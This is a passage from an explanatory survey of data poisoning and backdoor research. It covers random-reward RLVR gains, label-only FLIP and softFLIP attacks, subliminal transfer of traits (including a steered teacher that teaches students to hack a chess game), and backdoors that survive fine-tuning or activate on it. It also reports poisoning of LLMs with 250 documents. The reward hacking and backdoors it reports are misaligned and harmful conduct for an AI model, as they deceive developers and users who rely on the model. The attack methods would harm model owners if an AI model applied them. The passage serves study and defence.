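The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved when rewarded for wrong answers, though random rewards helped the smaller ones less. Other model families responded differently. OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, stayed roughly flat with wrong or random rewards and improved significantly only with correct ones. Meta's Llama 3 models gained little or got worse. Since the training set-up was the same, Shao and colleagues trace the difference to pre-training.

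### How random rewards can change a model

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem. Each answer has an advantage A, positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if below. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative one less likely. With random rewards, A does not depend on what the answer contains, so these changes should cancel out on average.

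They do not quite cancel, because GRPO limits how far each token's probability can move. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, the algorithm maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, increases stop once ρ passes 1.2 and decreases stop once it falls below 0.8. A token with an old probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, since its new probability would have to be 1.08. It can reach the lower one, at 0.72. Upward pushes on common tokens therefore always count, while some downward pushes do not, and the model does more of what it already did often. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to this clipping bias.

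One habit that grew was writing Python code while solving a problem, without running it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. Prompts that encouraged code also raised accuracy, which suggests that writing code itself helps.

The shift to code cannot explain the whole gain. The starting figures imply an overall accuracy of 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4%. Raising the share of code to 90%, with the same accuracy for each kind of answer, gives 57.6%, a gain of about 8 points, whereas random rewards added 21.4. Even if every answer had used code, accuracy would have reached only 60.9% at the starting rate, so the answers must also have improved in some other way.

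### Did the model already know the test?

One possibility is that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems during pre-training and that RLVR made it more likely to recall the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that such contamination makes results on these models unreliable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation and identifies layers that seem to switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to memorised answers. But it counts a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A problem the model had learned to solve would also be counted as leaked, so this evidence partly assumes its conclusion.

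Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, a yearly American mathematics competition, are more informative. On the 2024 problems, wrong and random rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 problems, which postdate the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Contamination would produce this pattern, but each year has only 30 problems, so a difference of a few points may be chance.

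*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination is needed to explain the effect. Its training datasets are not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, and it finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change the model's entropy (how widely it spreads its choices). But the model could still have been trained on leaked test problems. Both explanations may be partly right, because clipping could also strengthen a tendency to recall memorised answers.

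On either account, the improvement came from something Qwen2.5 had already learned in pre-training. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they could not have taught the model any. Shao and colleagues now write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

A rising score is therefore poor evidence that the rewards were correct. A developer who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the all-wrong answer set would see a large improvement and have little reason to check the labels. Training OLMo2 on wrong answers would produce almost no improvement. The main tests also covered only mathematics, so they would not have detected a change in the model's behaviour on other subjects, such as the change that training on insecure code caused in GPT-4o.

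## Labels supplied by another model

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, so the teacher supplies the labels. A small student can come close to a large teacher's accuracy and cost much less to run.

For a classifier, the teacher usually supplies its whole probability vector q instead of only its top class. The student then minimises

L = −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

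Since the entries of q add up to 1, the error that reaches the student's weights is p − q instead of p − y. Anyone who controls the teacher therefore controls the student's training targets, even if the developer chose every input.

### An ordinary backdoor stays behind

If the developer distils a backdoored teacher on clean images, which don't contain the trigger, the teacher classifies them normally and the student isn't trained on the bad behaviour. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) uses this as a defence, distilling a suspicious model on clean images to keep its useful knowledge and remove the backdoor.

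In the FLIP paper, Jha and colleagues tested whether a backdoor passes from a teacher model to a student trained on its labels. They backdoored the teacher in the ordinary way, with altered images, and it had a 99.9% attack success rate and 93.91% clean accuracy. The student had a 0.20% attack success rate and 94.39% clean accuracy. Networks trained on correct labels predict the attacker's target label about as often, so none of the backdoor seems to have passed to the student.

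### softFLIP

That teacher's attacker had not planned for distillation. One who has can use the soft labels that FLIP computes for every clean image before it rounds them to single classes. The modified attack, softFLIP, skips the rounding and mixes each soft label ỹ with the correct one-hot label y:

q = αy + (1 − α)ỹ

A larger α keeps the labels closer to the truth. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the ripple trigger. For comparison, Jha and colleagues tried rounded versions of the corrupted labels. They presumably rounded before mixing, because a vector that gives the true class 0.8 would round back to the true label.

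| Weight on true label, α | softFLIP, attack success | softFLIP, clean accuracy | Rounded, attack success | Rounded, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 98.7% | 92.97% | 95.2% | 92.59% |
| 0.4 | 96.0% | 93.13% | 89.7% | 92.87% |
| 0.6 | 95.6% | 93.25% | 90.0% | 93.25% |
| 0.8 | 86.1% | 93.67% | 57.3% | 93.56% |
| 0.9 | 33.6% | 93.91% | 3.9% | 94.12% |

With 1,500 hard flips, the attack success rate was 82.4% and clean accuracy was 92.17%. On the same network, softFLIP at α = 0.6 has higher values for both. Whenever α is above 0.5, the true class has the largest entry in every label, so a reviewer who looked only at the top class would find no mistakes in the 50,000 training images.

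Soft labels did not help on every network. On a ResNet-32, rounding the labels made almost no difference, and attack success at α = 0.8 was 99.0% either way. The three-pixel trigger remained weak, with only 44.5% success even at α = 0.

The attacker also has considerable advantages in this test. Jha and colleagues gave the designed vectors directly to the student and do not describe training a teacher network to produce them. The attacker must also know the developer's images in advance, which is more plausible for a labelling service than for a downloadable teacher. All the softFLIP students were ResNets, so the results don't cover pre-trained models.

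### Why a vector carries more than a class name

With ten classes, a label that names one class carries about 3.3 bits of information, while a label that gives a probability for each class has nine numbers that the attacker can set freely.

Returning label vectors instead of class names helps the attacker because FLIP tries to match a gradient. The head's gradient from a batch is the sum of (p − q)hᵀ over its images. If the attacker can return only class names, relabelling a truck as a deer changes this sum by the full (e_truck − e_deer)hᵀ. With vectors, the attacker can add 7% of that change for one truck and 20% for another. They can then match the target gradient more closely by making small errors in thousands of labels, none of which looks badly wrong.

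A benign teacher model also spreads a label's probability across several classes, but does so to help the student model learn. For example, a label of 0.90 truck, 0.08 car and 0.02 ship includes information about which other classes the picture resembles.

### Triggers made for distillation

Other attackers control the teacher's training and choose a trigger that can survive distillation. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) uses patterns that already occur in clean images, much like the clean-image backdoors described earlier. According to the paper, distillation erases an artificial trigger because the clean data does not contain it.

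For language models, *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors did not reliably pass through distillation. The paper instead builds a trigger from several tokens that are each common but rarely appear together. The distillation text therefore contains the individual tokens, but the developer is unlikely to come across the full trigger.

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* states that a backdoor transfers only if its trigger occurs naturally in the distillation data. This is not true of some language models that start from the same weights as their teacher.

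### Preferences in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student could acquire a teacher's trait from outputs that had nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models in these steps:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time.
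2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
4. A fresh copy of the same base model is fine-tuned on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

When the animal was the wolf, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named wolves 8.9% of the time before training and 50.4% after training with the best adapter size. The prompts are ordinary, and any number is an acceptable continuation, so a person checking the labels would have nothing to correct.

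As a control, Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all the answers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that this sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The shuffled data contained the same numbers, so most of the signal in this case must have been in their order or in how they related to the prompts.

In *Beyond Owls*, a separate paper from the one on conditional misalignment, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used stronger controls and studied a more worrying trait. They steered Qwen3.6-27B by adding a vector to its activations so that it cheated at a computer chess game that a model can win only by hacking. The steered teacher won 90.6% of its games and then generated 100,000 lists of numbers. Students trained on these lists tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the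 original model.

The control students learned from numbers generated by the unsteered model or by models steered with random vectors. They hacked in at most 7.3% of games, so neither training on numbers nor steering the teacher at random explains the result. Each of the three main students played only 64 games, so their exact hacking rate is somewhat uncertain.

### The theorem about one small step

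Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher. The simplified version below makes the same kind of assumptions as the derivation in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026; not the group that studied emergent misalignment).

Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights. The teacher takes one small gradient step to lower some loss L_T, such as its error on a task, so its weights change by

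d = −η_T ∇L_T(θ₀)

Now take any input x, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on x with respect to its weights at θ₀. The teacher's outputs on x differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small step to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

Δ = ηJᵀJd

The inner product of the two changes is

d · Δ = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher. Since ∇L_T = −d/η_T, the student's step changes the teacher's loss by about

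∇L_T · Δ = −(η/η_T)‖Jd‖² ≤ 0

This means the student gets better at the teacher's task, or at least no worse, even if x is unrelated to that task.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The teacher's step is d = (0.1, 0.2), and the student imitates the teacher on the input (1, −1). Their outputs differ by 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the student's weights change by η(−0.1, 0.1). The first weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the second moves in the same direction and contributes more to the inner product of the two changes, which is 0.01η.

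The proof assumes that both models start from the same weights and that the steps are small enough for the linear approximation to hold. It does not show how much the student learns. If the teacher's step did not change its outputs on x, then Jd = 0 and the student learns nothing. If the two models start from different weights, the student is also trained to imitate the teacher in every other way they differ, and the inner product can be negative.

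The theorem does not directly cover the animal experiments, in which a system prompt changes the teacher's outputs but not its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the system prompt acts much like a vector added to the teacher's activations, and that fine-tuning teaches the student to add a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Across 16 animals, those that transferred also tended to be the ones whose vectors could steer the original model.

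### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the theorem's setting with a small classifier of handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network has ten outputs for the digits and three auxiliary outputs with no meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits using only the ten digit outputs. Its auxiliary outputs change too, because they depend on the same hidden layers.

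The student starts from the teacher's original random weights and is trained on images of pure noise to match only the three auxiliary outputs. Its training data contains no digits or digit labels. Its accuracy on real test digits averaged 55.28%, compared with about 10% for guessing, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

Training the student produces no gradient for the weights that connect its hidden layers to its digit outputs, so those weights keep their random starting values. All of the improvement must therefore come from the hidden layers. In the frozen vision transformer, by contrast, the labels could change only the head.

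The theorem covers one training step, while these students took hundreds. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared the gradient from imitation with the gradient that would have improved digit recognition at each step. The two pointed partly in the same direction on 78% of steps, but the overlap was slight, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When the researchers removed the shared part from each update, digit accuracy fell to 10.14%, although the student imitated the auxiliary outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the shared part caused the trait to transfer in this small network. Removing it is not a practical defence, because doing so requires labelled examples of the trait.

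### Searching for labels and sharing weights

FLIP and subliminal learning both steer a model's weights through its training targets alone, and both need those targets to produce gradients in the right direction. FLIP has to search for labels that do this, starting from checkpoints that only the attacker has. The attack still works when the victim starts from different random weights.

In subliminal learning, the labels are the teacher's unaltered outputs. These differ from the student's outputs because the two models' weights differ, and training the student to imitate them moves its weights toward the teacher's. This works reliably only if both models' weights respond to training in the same way, which starting from the same weights ensures. An attacker therefore does not need to know the training inputs, but does need an altered copy of the model that the victim will start from.

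Pre-trained models make that condition easy to meet, since a developer may fine-tune teacher and student from the same published checkpoint. Kitkana and Arora note that starting the student from the teacher's weights often improves distillation. Jha and colleagues do not mention shared starting weights in their test of the ordinary backdoored teacher, so the two networks probably started independently. If so, their 0.20% figure is weak evidence about distillation between models that start from the same pre-trained weights.

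### A backdoor hidden in numbers

To test that case, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and in English otherwise. This model, the teacher, then continued lists of numbers that contained no names and no French. The researchers kept the half most characteristic of the teacher, about 90,000 lists, and trained a copy of the original model, the student, to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. They restricted those probabilities to the 29 tokens that occur in valid lists, so the student could not learn from the teacher's probability for a French word.

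The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the other prompts. The rate was 20.2% for female names that the teacher had never trained on. Rates across three runs ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%, well below the teacher's 95.5%, but the students still learned to answer in French when prompts had female names, from data that contained neither French answers nor female names.

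Training on the numbers the teacher wrote, without its probabilities, was much less efficient. A student first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples, and its success rate peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. This run also used a different kind of teacher and adapter. The advantage of probabilities here is similar to softFLIP's. If the teacher samples a token from q, the one-hot label equals q on average, so the average gradient is the same, but each sample adds noise. When the useful part of the gradient is as small as in the digit experiment, averaging out that noise can take a lot of data.

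The signal can also be concentrated in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that, in one set of lists from a teacher that favoured owls, five tokens per sequence accounted for 67% of the difference in likelihood between biased and neutral prompts. But *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that removing the first token on which the teacher and base model disagreed only weakened the effect, which still grew with more data.

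Some skills barely transfer from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random network, a task that could not have appeared in pre-training. On the best of three such networks, the student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. On the other two, the student did slightly worse than the formula. A student trained on sampled tokens instead of the teacher's probabilities explained none of the variation.

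### When the base models differ

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues also found no transfer between model families in a letter-counting task. Training on a Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised another Qwen model's accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. Nemotron, a model from a different family, scored 9.5% after training on the same teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since it reached 80.9% when the researchers trained it directly on counting.

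Tang and colleagues challenge the idea that a teacher and student must share a base model for a preference to pass between them. They worked mainly with Pythia-160M, a small language model, and variants of it that differ in their initial random weights, the order of their pre-training data or both. They retrained the variants that differ only in initial weights, because the published versions turned out not to use different random seeds for those weights. The teachers favoured an animal, and the students trained on numbers the teachers generated, under many training settings. The table shows the share of students that were more likely to name the animal than any control student, and the median gain among those students alone.

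| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these shares are far above chance. They are consistent with the theorem, which shows that a shared starting point is sufficient under its assumptions but does not show that it is necessary. The size of the effect still depends heavily on a shared starting point, since the median gain falls from 35.3 points to 6.0 when only the order of the pre-training data changes. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the students' general language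 ability.

Number frequencies may explain part of this. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, drawing each number with the same frequency as the teacher had used it to begin an answer. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. If different models learn similar links between certain numbers and certain animals from their pre-training text, those frequencies could affect both in similar ways. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

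The researchers also found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models when the students learned from the teacher's full probabilities. This is weaker evidence of a hidden channel, because the full probabilities include those for animal names. In a related test, leaving animal names out of the loss removed almost all of the transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

### Which training settings allow it

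Subliminal learning can fail even with a shared base model. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning, and they call it an artefact of LoRA. But Tang and colleagues found it under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M. They used plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had thought would not work, and needed a much higher learning rate than usual. Some of the failures may therefore reflect the choice of settings, and the difference in model size could also matter.

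The student's preference can also depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student with a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. The student then named wolves 97.9% of the time with that prompt, but 0.9% of the time with Qwen's default prompt. The training prompt thus worked like an unintended trigger.

Experiments outside text have only begun. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that animal preferences transferred in models that process images and text, but the transfer depended on the model, the training procedure and the task used to pass on the preferences.

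Data can carry a teacher's trait even when a student trained on it does not acquire that trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) approximately recovered the teacher's system prompt from its outputs, even when training on those outputs hardly changed the student's behaviour, as happened with two Llama 3 models. Another student, or the same one trained with different settings, might still acquire the trait from the same data.

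## What remains after the weights are fine-tuned again

When the university laboratory in the opening example fine-tunes the hospital group's weights on correct labels, it may undo the effects of the wrong labels. How much it undoes depends partly on how the laboratory trains and partly on what the attacker was able to change.

### Wrong translations followed by correct ones

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, poisoned one stage of training and kept the other clean. Their model translates German into English, so its labels are English sentences. The attack was meant to make the model translate the German words for "immigrants" as "illegal immigrants" and translate everything else normally.

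They pre-trained the model on IWSLT2016, about 197,000 sentence pairs from transcribed talks, and fine-tuned it on News Commentary v15, about 361,000 pairs. In the first test, they added between 2 and 8,192 poisoned pairs to the pre-training data and between 2 and 1,024 pairs with the correct translation to the fine-tuning data. They then had the model translate 5,000 other sentences about immigrants and counted a translation as a success only if it contained the exact malicious phrase.

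Very little of the attack survived further fine-tuning. The success rate, averaged over all 13 amounts of poisoned data, was 3% at its highest and almost zero in most cases. That average could hide a stronger effect, because a success rate of 39% at the largest amount and zero at the other 12 would also average 3%.

The highest rate came with eight correct pairs in the fine-tuning data. With four or fewer, the model did not even produce the word "immigrants". Xu and colleagues had apparently removed the 823 fine-tuning pairs that already contained the word, so the model saw it only a few times and seems to have forgotten how to translate it. So the attack disappeared partly through general forgetting, not only because correct examples replaced the wrong ones.

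### Could a translator have done it?

This attack is close to label-only poisoning because each poisoned pair keeps a real German sentence unchanged and alters only the English. However, the attacker adds new pairs to the dataset instead of altering existing ones. In the paper's scenario, the attacker publishes bilingual web pages and waits for a crawler to collect them. When Xu and colleagues tested this with a standard tool for extracting sentence pairs, 35% of their poisoned pairs passed its filters, compared with 42% of clean ones.

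A dishonest translator hired by the developer to translate a fixed set of German sentences would be a true label-only attacker. In IWSLT2016, that translator would have only 33 pairs that mention immigrants to corrupt, and none that contain "help refugees", the paper's other target phrase.

Thirty-three poisoned pairs might be enough to attack the model before any further training. With 32 poisoned pairs and no correct ones, training from scratch gave a success rate of at least 65%. But the translator could not reach the thousands of poisoned pairs used in the larger tests, and even those had little remaining effect on average after clean fine-tuning.

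### Poisoning the second stage instead

In the reverse test, the pre-training data contained 128, 1,024 or 8,192 correct examples of the word, and the fine-tuning data contained the poisoned ones. Xu and colleagues also trained a model from scratch on the fine-tuning set, with the same correct and poisoned examples mixed together. The attack succeeded more often against the fine-tuned model than against the one trained from scratch.

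The comparison mainly shows that timing matters, not that pre-trained models are easier to poison. Correct examples counteract the wrong ones throughout training in the model trained from scratch, whereas in the fine-tuned model they come only in the earlier stage, and their effect fades just as the malicious translation's did.

The same pattern appeared in a much larger system, the winner of a 2019 translation competition. Xu and colleagues trained it from scratch on 29.6 million sentence pairs, 6,356 of which contained the correct translation. The attack succeeded 15.6% of the time with 1,024 poisoned pairs and 87.3% of the time with 4,096. When they instead fine-tuned the published system on IWSLT2016, 32 poisoned pairs were enough for a success rate near 80%.

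For the hospital group and the laboratory, this suggests that wrong labels are most dangerous in the last round of training before a model goes into use. But the translation model did the same task in both stages, and its fine-tuning data included correct translations of the attacked phrase. A set of fracture scans would contain no corrected chest X-rays.

### Why a new head does not help

Some attackers design a backdoor to survive reuse. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early example, the latent backdoor. The attacker retrains a public image model before others download it, which goes far beyond changing labels. The backdoor targets a class that the public model does not recognise but a later user will probably add, such as a particular employee in a face recognition system.

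The attack ties the trigger to features instead of to a label. Write B for the backbone, x for any image, t for the trigger and z for a real picture of the target. The attacker adjusts the weights until

B(x + t) ≈ B(z)

Someone who downloads the model throws away its head and trains a new one, h, on the frozen backbone. The new head receives nearly the same features in both cases, so

h(B(x + t)) ≈ h(B(z))

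If the new head has learned to recognise the target, it will also classify any image with the trigger as the target. The user's own correct labels complete the attack, because they train the head to associate the target with features that the trigger also produces.

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks, using at most 50 pictures of the target. In each task, the user trained only the last one or two layers. The attack succeeded 96.6% of the time on handwritten digits and 100% on traffic signs, faces and irises. On ordinary images, the attacked models' accuracy was comparable to that of clean models in three of the tasks. On faces it was 91.8%, compared with 97.4% for a model built from clean weights, although the paper describes the attacked models' accuracy as comparable.

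In the face model, the attacker had matched the features at the 14th of 16 layers, and attack success fell to 0% if the user fine-tuned any earlier layer. Users with little data may still prefer to freeze those layers, because accuracy on ordinary images dropped as users fine-tuned more layers.

### What full fine-tuning does to a trigger

The linear model from the section on text classifiers helps explain why full fine-tuning removes some triggers and not others. If B is a matrix, adding a trigger to an image adds a fixed vector to its features:

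B(x + t) = Bx + Bt

A training step on an image x changes B in proportion to −e v xᵀ, where e is the error and v the head, so the trigger's contribution Bt changes in proportion to

−e v (x · t)

This is zero if the trigger is perpendicular to the training image, so a pattern that never occurs in the user's data, such as an odd patch in one corner, can keep its old contribution to the features. But the features of the real classes move, and the head moves with them. The patch's contribution may then no longer point towards the target class, even though no training image corrected it.

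If a trigger overlaps with pictures of the target class, however, training on those pictures also changes Bt, so the trigger's contribution tends to follow the class. Real networks are not linear, but later attacks rely on much the same idea.

For text, *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) had already reported backdoors that survived fine-tuning. Its method, RIPPLe, alters the weights to limit interference between the backdoor and later training. On sentiment classification, the poisoned models gave the attacker's label to nearly 100% of triggered texts in most settings, even when the attacker did not know which dataset the user would fine-tune on. On spam detection, which was harder, a variant of the method kept ordinary accuracy high but did not produce a strong backdoor.

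Xu and colleagues suggest that their own attack faded because it did not optimise the weights against the later training data, whereas RIPPLe can. The attacker's access to the weights is probably the more important difference, since RIPPLe also worked when the attacker's dataset differed from the user's.

### Backdoors that survive full fine-tuning

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, applied to image models the idea of a trigger that resembles its target. (This is a different Wang from those who studied persona features and longer answers.) In their attack, TransTroj, the attacker first looks for a faint pattern over the whole image that makes a clean model's features resemble those of the target class. The attacker then alters the weights to bring the two sets of features closer, while keeping the features of ordinary images almost unchanged.

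The attacker needs ten pictures of the target class from the internet and 50,000 unlabelled photographs, but not the user's dataset. The target class must be one of the classes in that dataset.

Wang and colleagues attached a new head and fine-tuned all the weights for 20 epochs on each of six datasets, including CIFAR-10, traffic signs and pet breeds. They compared TransTroj with BadEncoder and NeuBA, two earlier attacks in which the attacker also sets the weights. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success across the six datasets.

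| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 1.0–81.3% | 3.8–75.1% | 0.1–0.4% |
| NeuBA | 2.9–13.7% | 48.7–63.9% | 56.3–82.0% |
| TransTroj | 98.7–100% | 91.5–100% | 99.4–100% |

Controlling the weights is therefore not enough to make a backdoor survive further fine-tuning. BadEncoder almost disappeared from the vision transformer on every dataset. Like the latent backdoor, it was designed for users who leave the backbone frozen.

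It is less clear how much of TransTroj's success comes from the altered weights. Even in a clean model, the pattern makes an image somewhat resemble the target class, so it might also cause errors in a model fine-tuned from clean weights. The main comparison does not include that control. If the pattern worked there too, part of the attack's success would come from a general weakness of image models rather than from the altered weights the user inherited.

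Replacing more of the network weakened the attack but also substantially reduced accuracy. When Wang and colleagues reset the last four convolutional layers of a ResNet-18 to random weights before fine-tuning it on pet breeds, attack success fell from 99.7% to 32.9%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 88.3% to 79.5%.

### A backdoor that fine-tuning switches on

*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the user's fine-tuning part of the attack. Before publishing the weights, the attacker simulates several steps of fine-tuning on public data, then adjusts the starting weights so that the trigger works after those steps but not before. Another term in the loss keeps the published model's predictions close to those of a clean model.

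The experiment used CLIP, a model that links pictures to captions, with ImageNet as the attacker's public data. The user fine-tuned with LoRA on one of five other datasets. Before fine-tuning, the trigger succeeded less than 1% of the time. Afterwards, it succeeded more than 99% of the time on all five. The low starting rate makes it less likely that the trigger is just a pattern that fools any model, which is a concern with TransTroj.

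Li and colleagues also compared ways of fine-tuning on Caltech101, a set of photographs of about 100 kinds of object.

| What the user trained | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 89.2% | 96.5% |
| LoRA adapters | 93.8% | 99.5% |
| Normalisation layers only | 92.5% | 99.0% |
| Bias terms only (BitFit) | 94.0% | 95.9% |
| Added prompt vectors only | 90.3% | 94.1% |

Full fine-tuning, which removed the latent backdoor completely, made little difference here. But these figures come from a setting that was easier for the attacker than the five-dataset test. The default result in this comparison matches the experiment in which the attacker prepared the backdoor on half of Caltech101's classes and the user trained on the other half, so the attacker had pictures from the same collection as the user.

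The user also had only 16 pictures per class, or roughly 800 in total. Extending training from 20 epochs to 50 had little effect, but the longer training reused the same few pictures. Fine-tuning on a hospital's tens of thousands of scans might change the weights much more. It is also unclear how an attacker who knows nothing about the user's dataset could target its first class, as these tests do.

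The comparison attacks in the same study are more relevant to ordinary poisoning. One of them, BadNets, plants a standard backdoor triggered by a patch. When the attacker used ImageNet and the user fine-tuned with LoRA on another dataset, its success rate fell from over 90% to between 4.5% and 63.6%. When attacker and user worked with different classes from the same dataset, it stayed between 69.0% and 98.6%. A backdoor without any special design can survive quite well if the second task uses similar images and the user changes few weights.

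### How far a few poisoned examples go

All these attackers set the weights themselves or, in the case of BadNets, altered the inputs. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied an attacker who can only slip examples into someone else's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

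They found the same in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on harmless instructions, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase and were paired with compliant answers. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the harmless data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5-turbo behaved the same way when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public service.

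A label-only attacker cannot count on so few poisoned examples being enough. The trigger phrase was three Latin-sounding words that almost never occur in ordinary text, so no correct examples trained the model to respond to it differently. Someone who can change only labels has to use words or images already in the data, and other examples containing them may be correctly labeled, as they were in the large translation system.

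To study persistence, Souly and colleagues used Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with published checkpoints from partway through training. They taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. Attack success started at nearly 100% and declined slowly. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier batches. They compared only three mixtures, so they drew no conclusion about which made the behavior last longest.

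In another run, they added five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's training and then continued with clean data. Attack success again declined slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. The five batches were a small fraction of the 143,000 in the full run, but at 1,024 texts each, they contained about 5,000 poisoned texts.

Clean training also made this backdoor more precise. At first, some phrases that resembled the trigger could make the model switch to German. The model quickly stopped responding to these phrases, but its response to the real trigger lasted longer. A developer who tested similar phrases after the clean training would have been less likely to notice the backdoor.

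Further training on similar text is a mild test of whether a backdoor lasts, however. Souly and colleagues state that their pre-training backdoors did not survive post-training, the stage that turns a language model into an assistant. They caution that they used only small models and supervised fine-tuning. They also cite 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues, who inserted backdoors after pre-training and found that they did survive, particularly in larger models.

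### What each attacker controlled

The comparison should include the image model that learned to overlook traffic lights and GPT-4o after training on insecure code, both described earlier, because the attacker changed only labels in each case.

| Attack | What the attacker controlled | Later clean training | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing traffic lights | Labels | Same task, backbone frozen | 65% success, down from about 90% |
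| Insecure code in GPT-4o | Written answers | About 140 correct answers on health | 0.5% misaligned answers |
| Malicious translation, Xu and colleagues | Added pairs with real German and false English | Same task, different texts | At most 3% success on average |
| BadNets, tested by Li and colleagues | Whole examples | LoRA on a new dataset | 4.5–63.6% success |
| Switch to German, Souly and colleagues | Whole examples | At least 1,700 steps of pre-training | Slow decline from nearly 100% |
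| Latent backdoor, Yao and colleagues | Training process and weights | Last one or two layers | 96.6–100% success |
| Latent backdoor in the face model | Training process and weights | Layers before the altered one as well | 0% success |
| RIPPLe | Weights | Sentiment classification | Almost 100% in most settings |
| TransTroj, Wang and colleagues | Weights | All weights, six datasets | 91.5–100% success |
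| Dormant backdoor, Li and colleagues | Weights | Five kinds of fine-tuning | 94.1–99.5% success |

Backdoor success rates above 90% after a user fine-tuned every weight on a new dataset have come only from attackers who set the published weights themselves. These attackers could simulate reuse of the model and adjust the backdoor until it survived. An attacker who only supplies labels has to leave the training to the model's owner.

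The attacks in the table differ in much more than the attacker's access, so the table can't show how much each added kind of access increases persistence. For example, the backbone in the traffic light attack stayed frozen during the later training, which could explain why that attack appears more durable than the malicious translation. A fair comparison would plant the same trigger in separate copies of the same model through labels, whole examples and direct changes to the weights, then apply the same clean fine-tuning to each copy.

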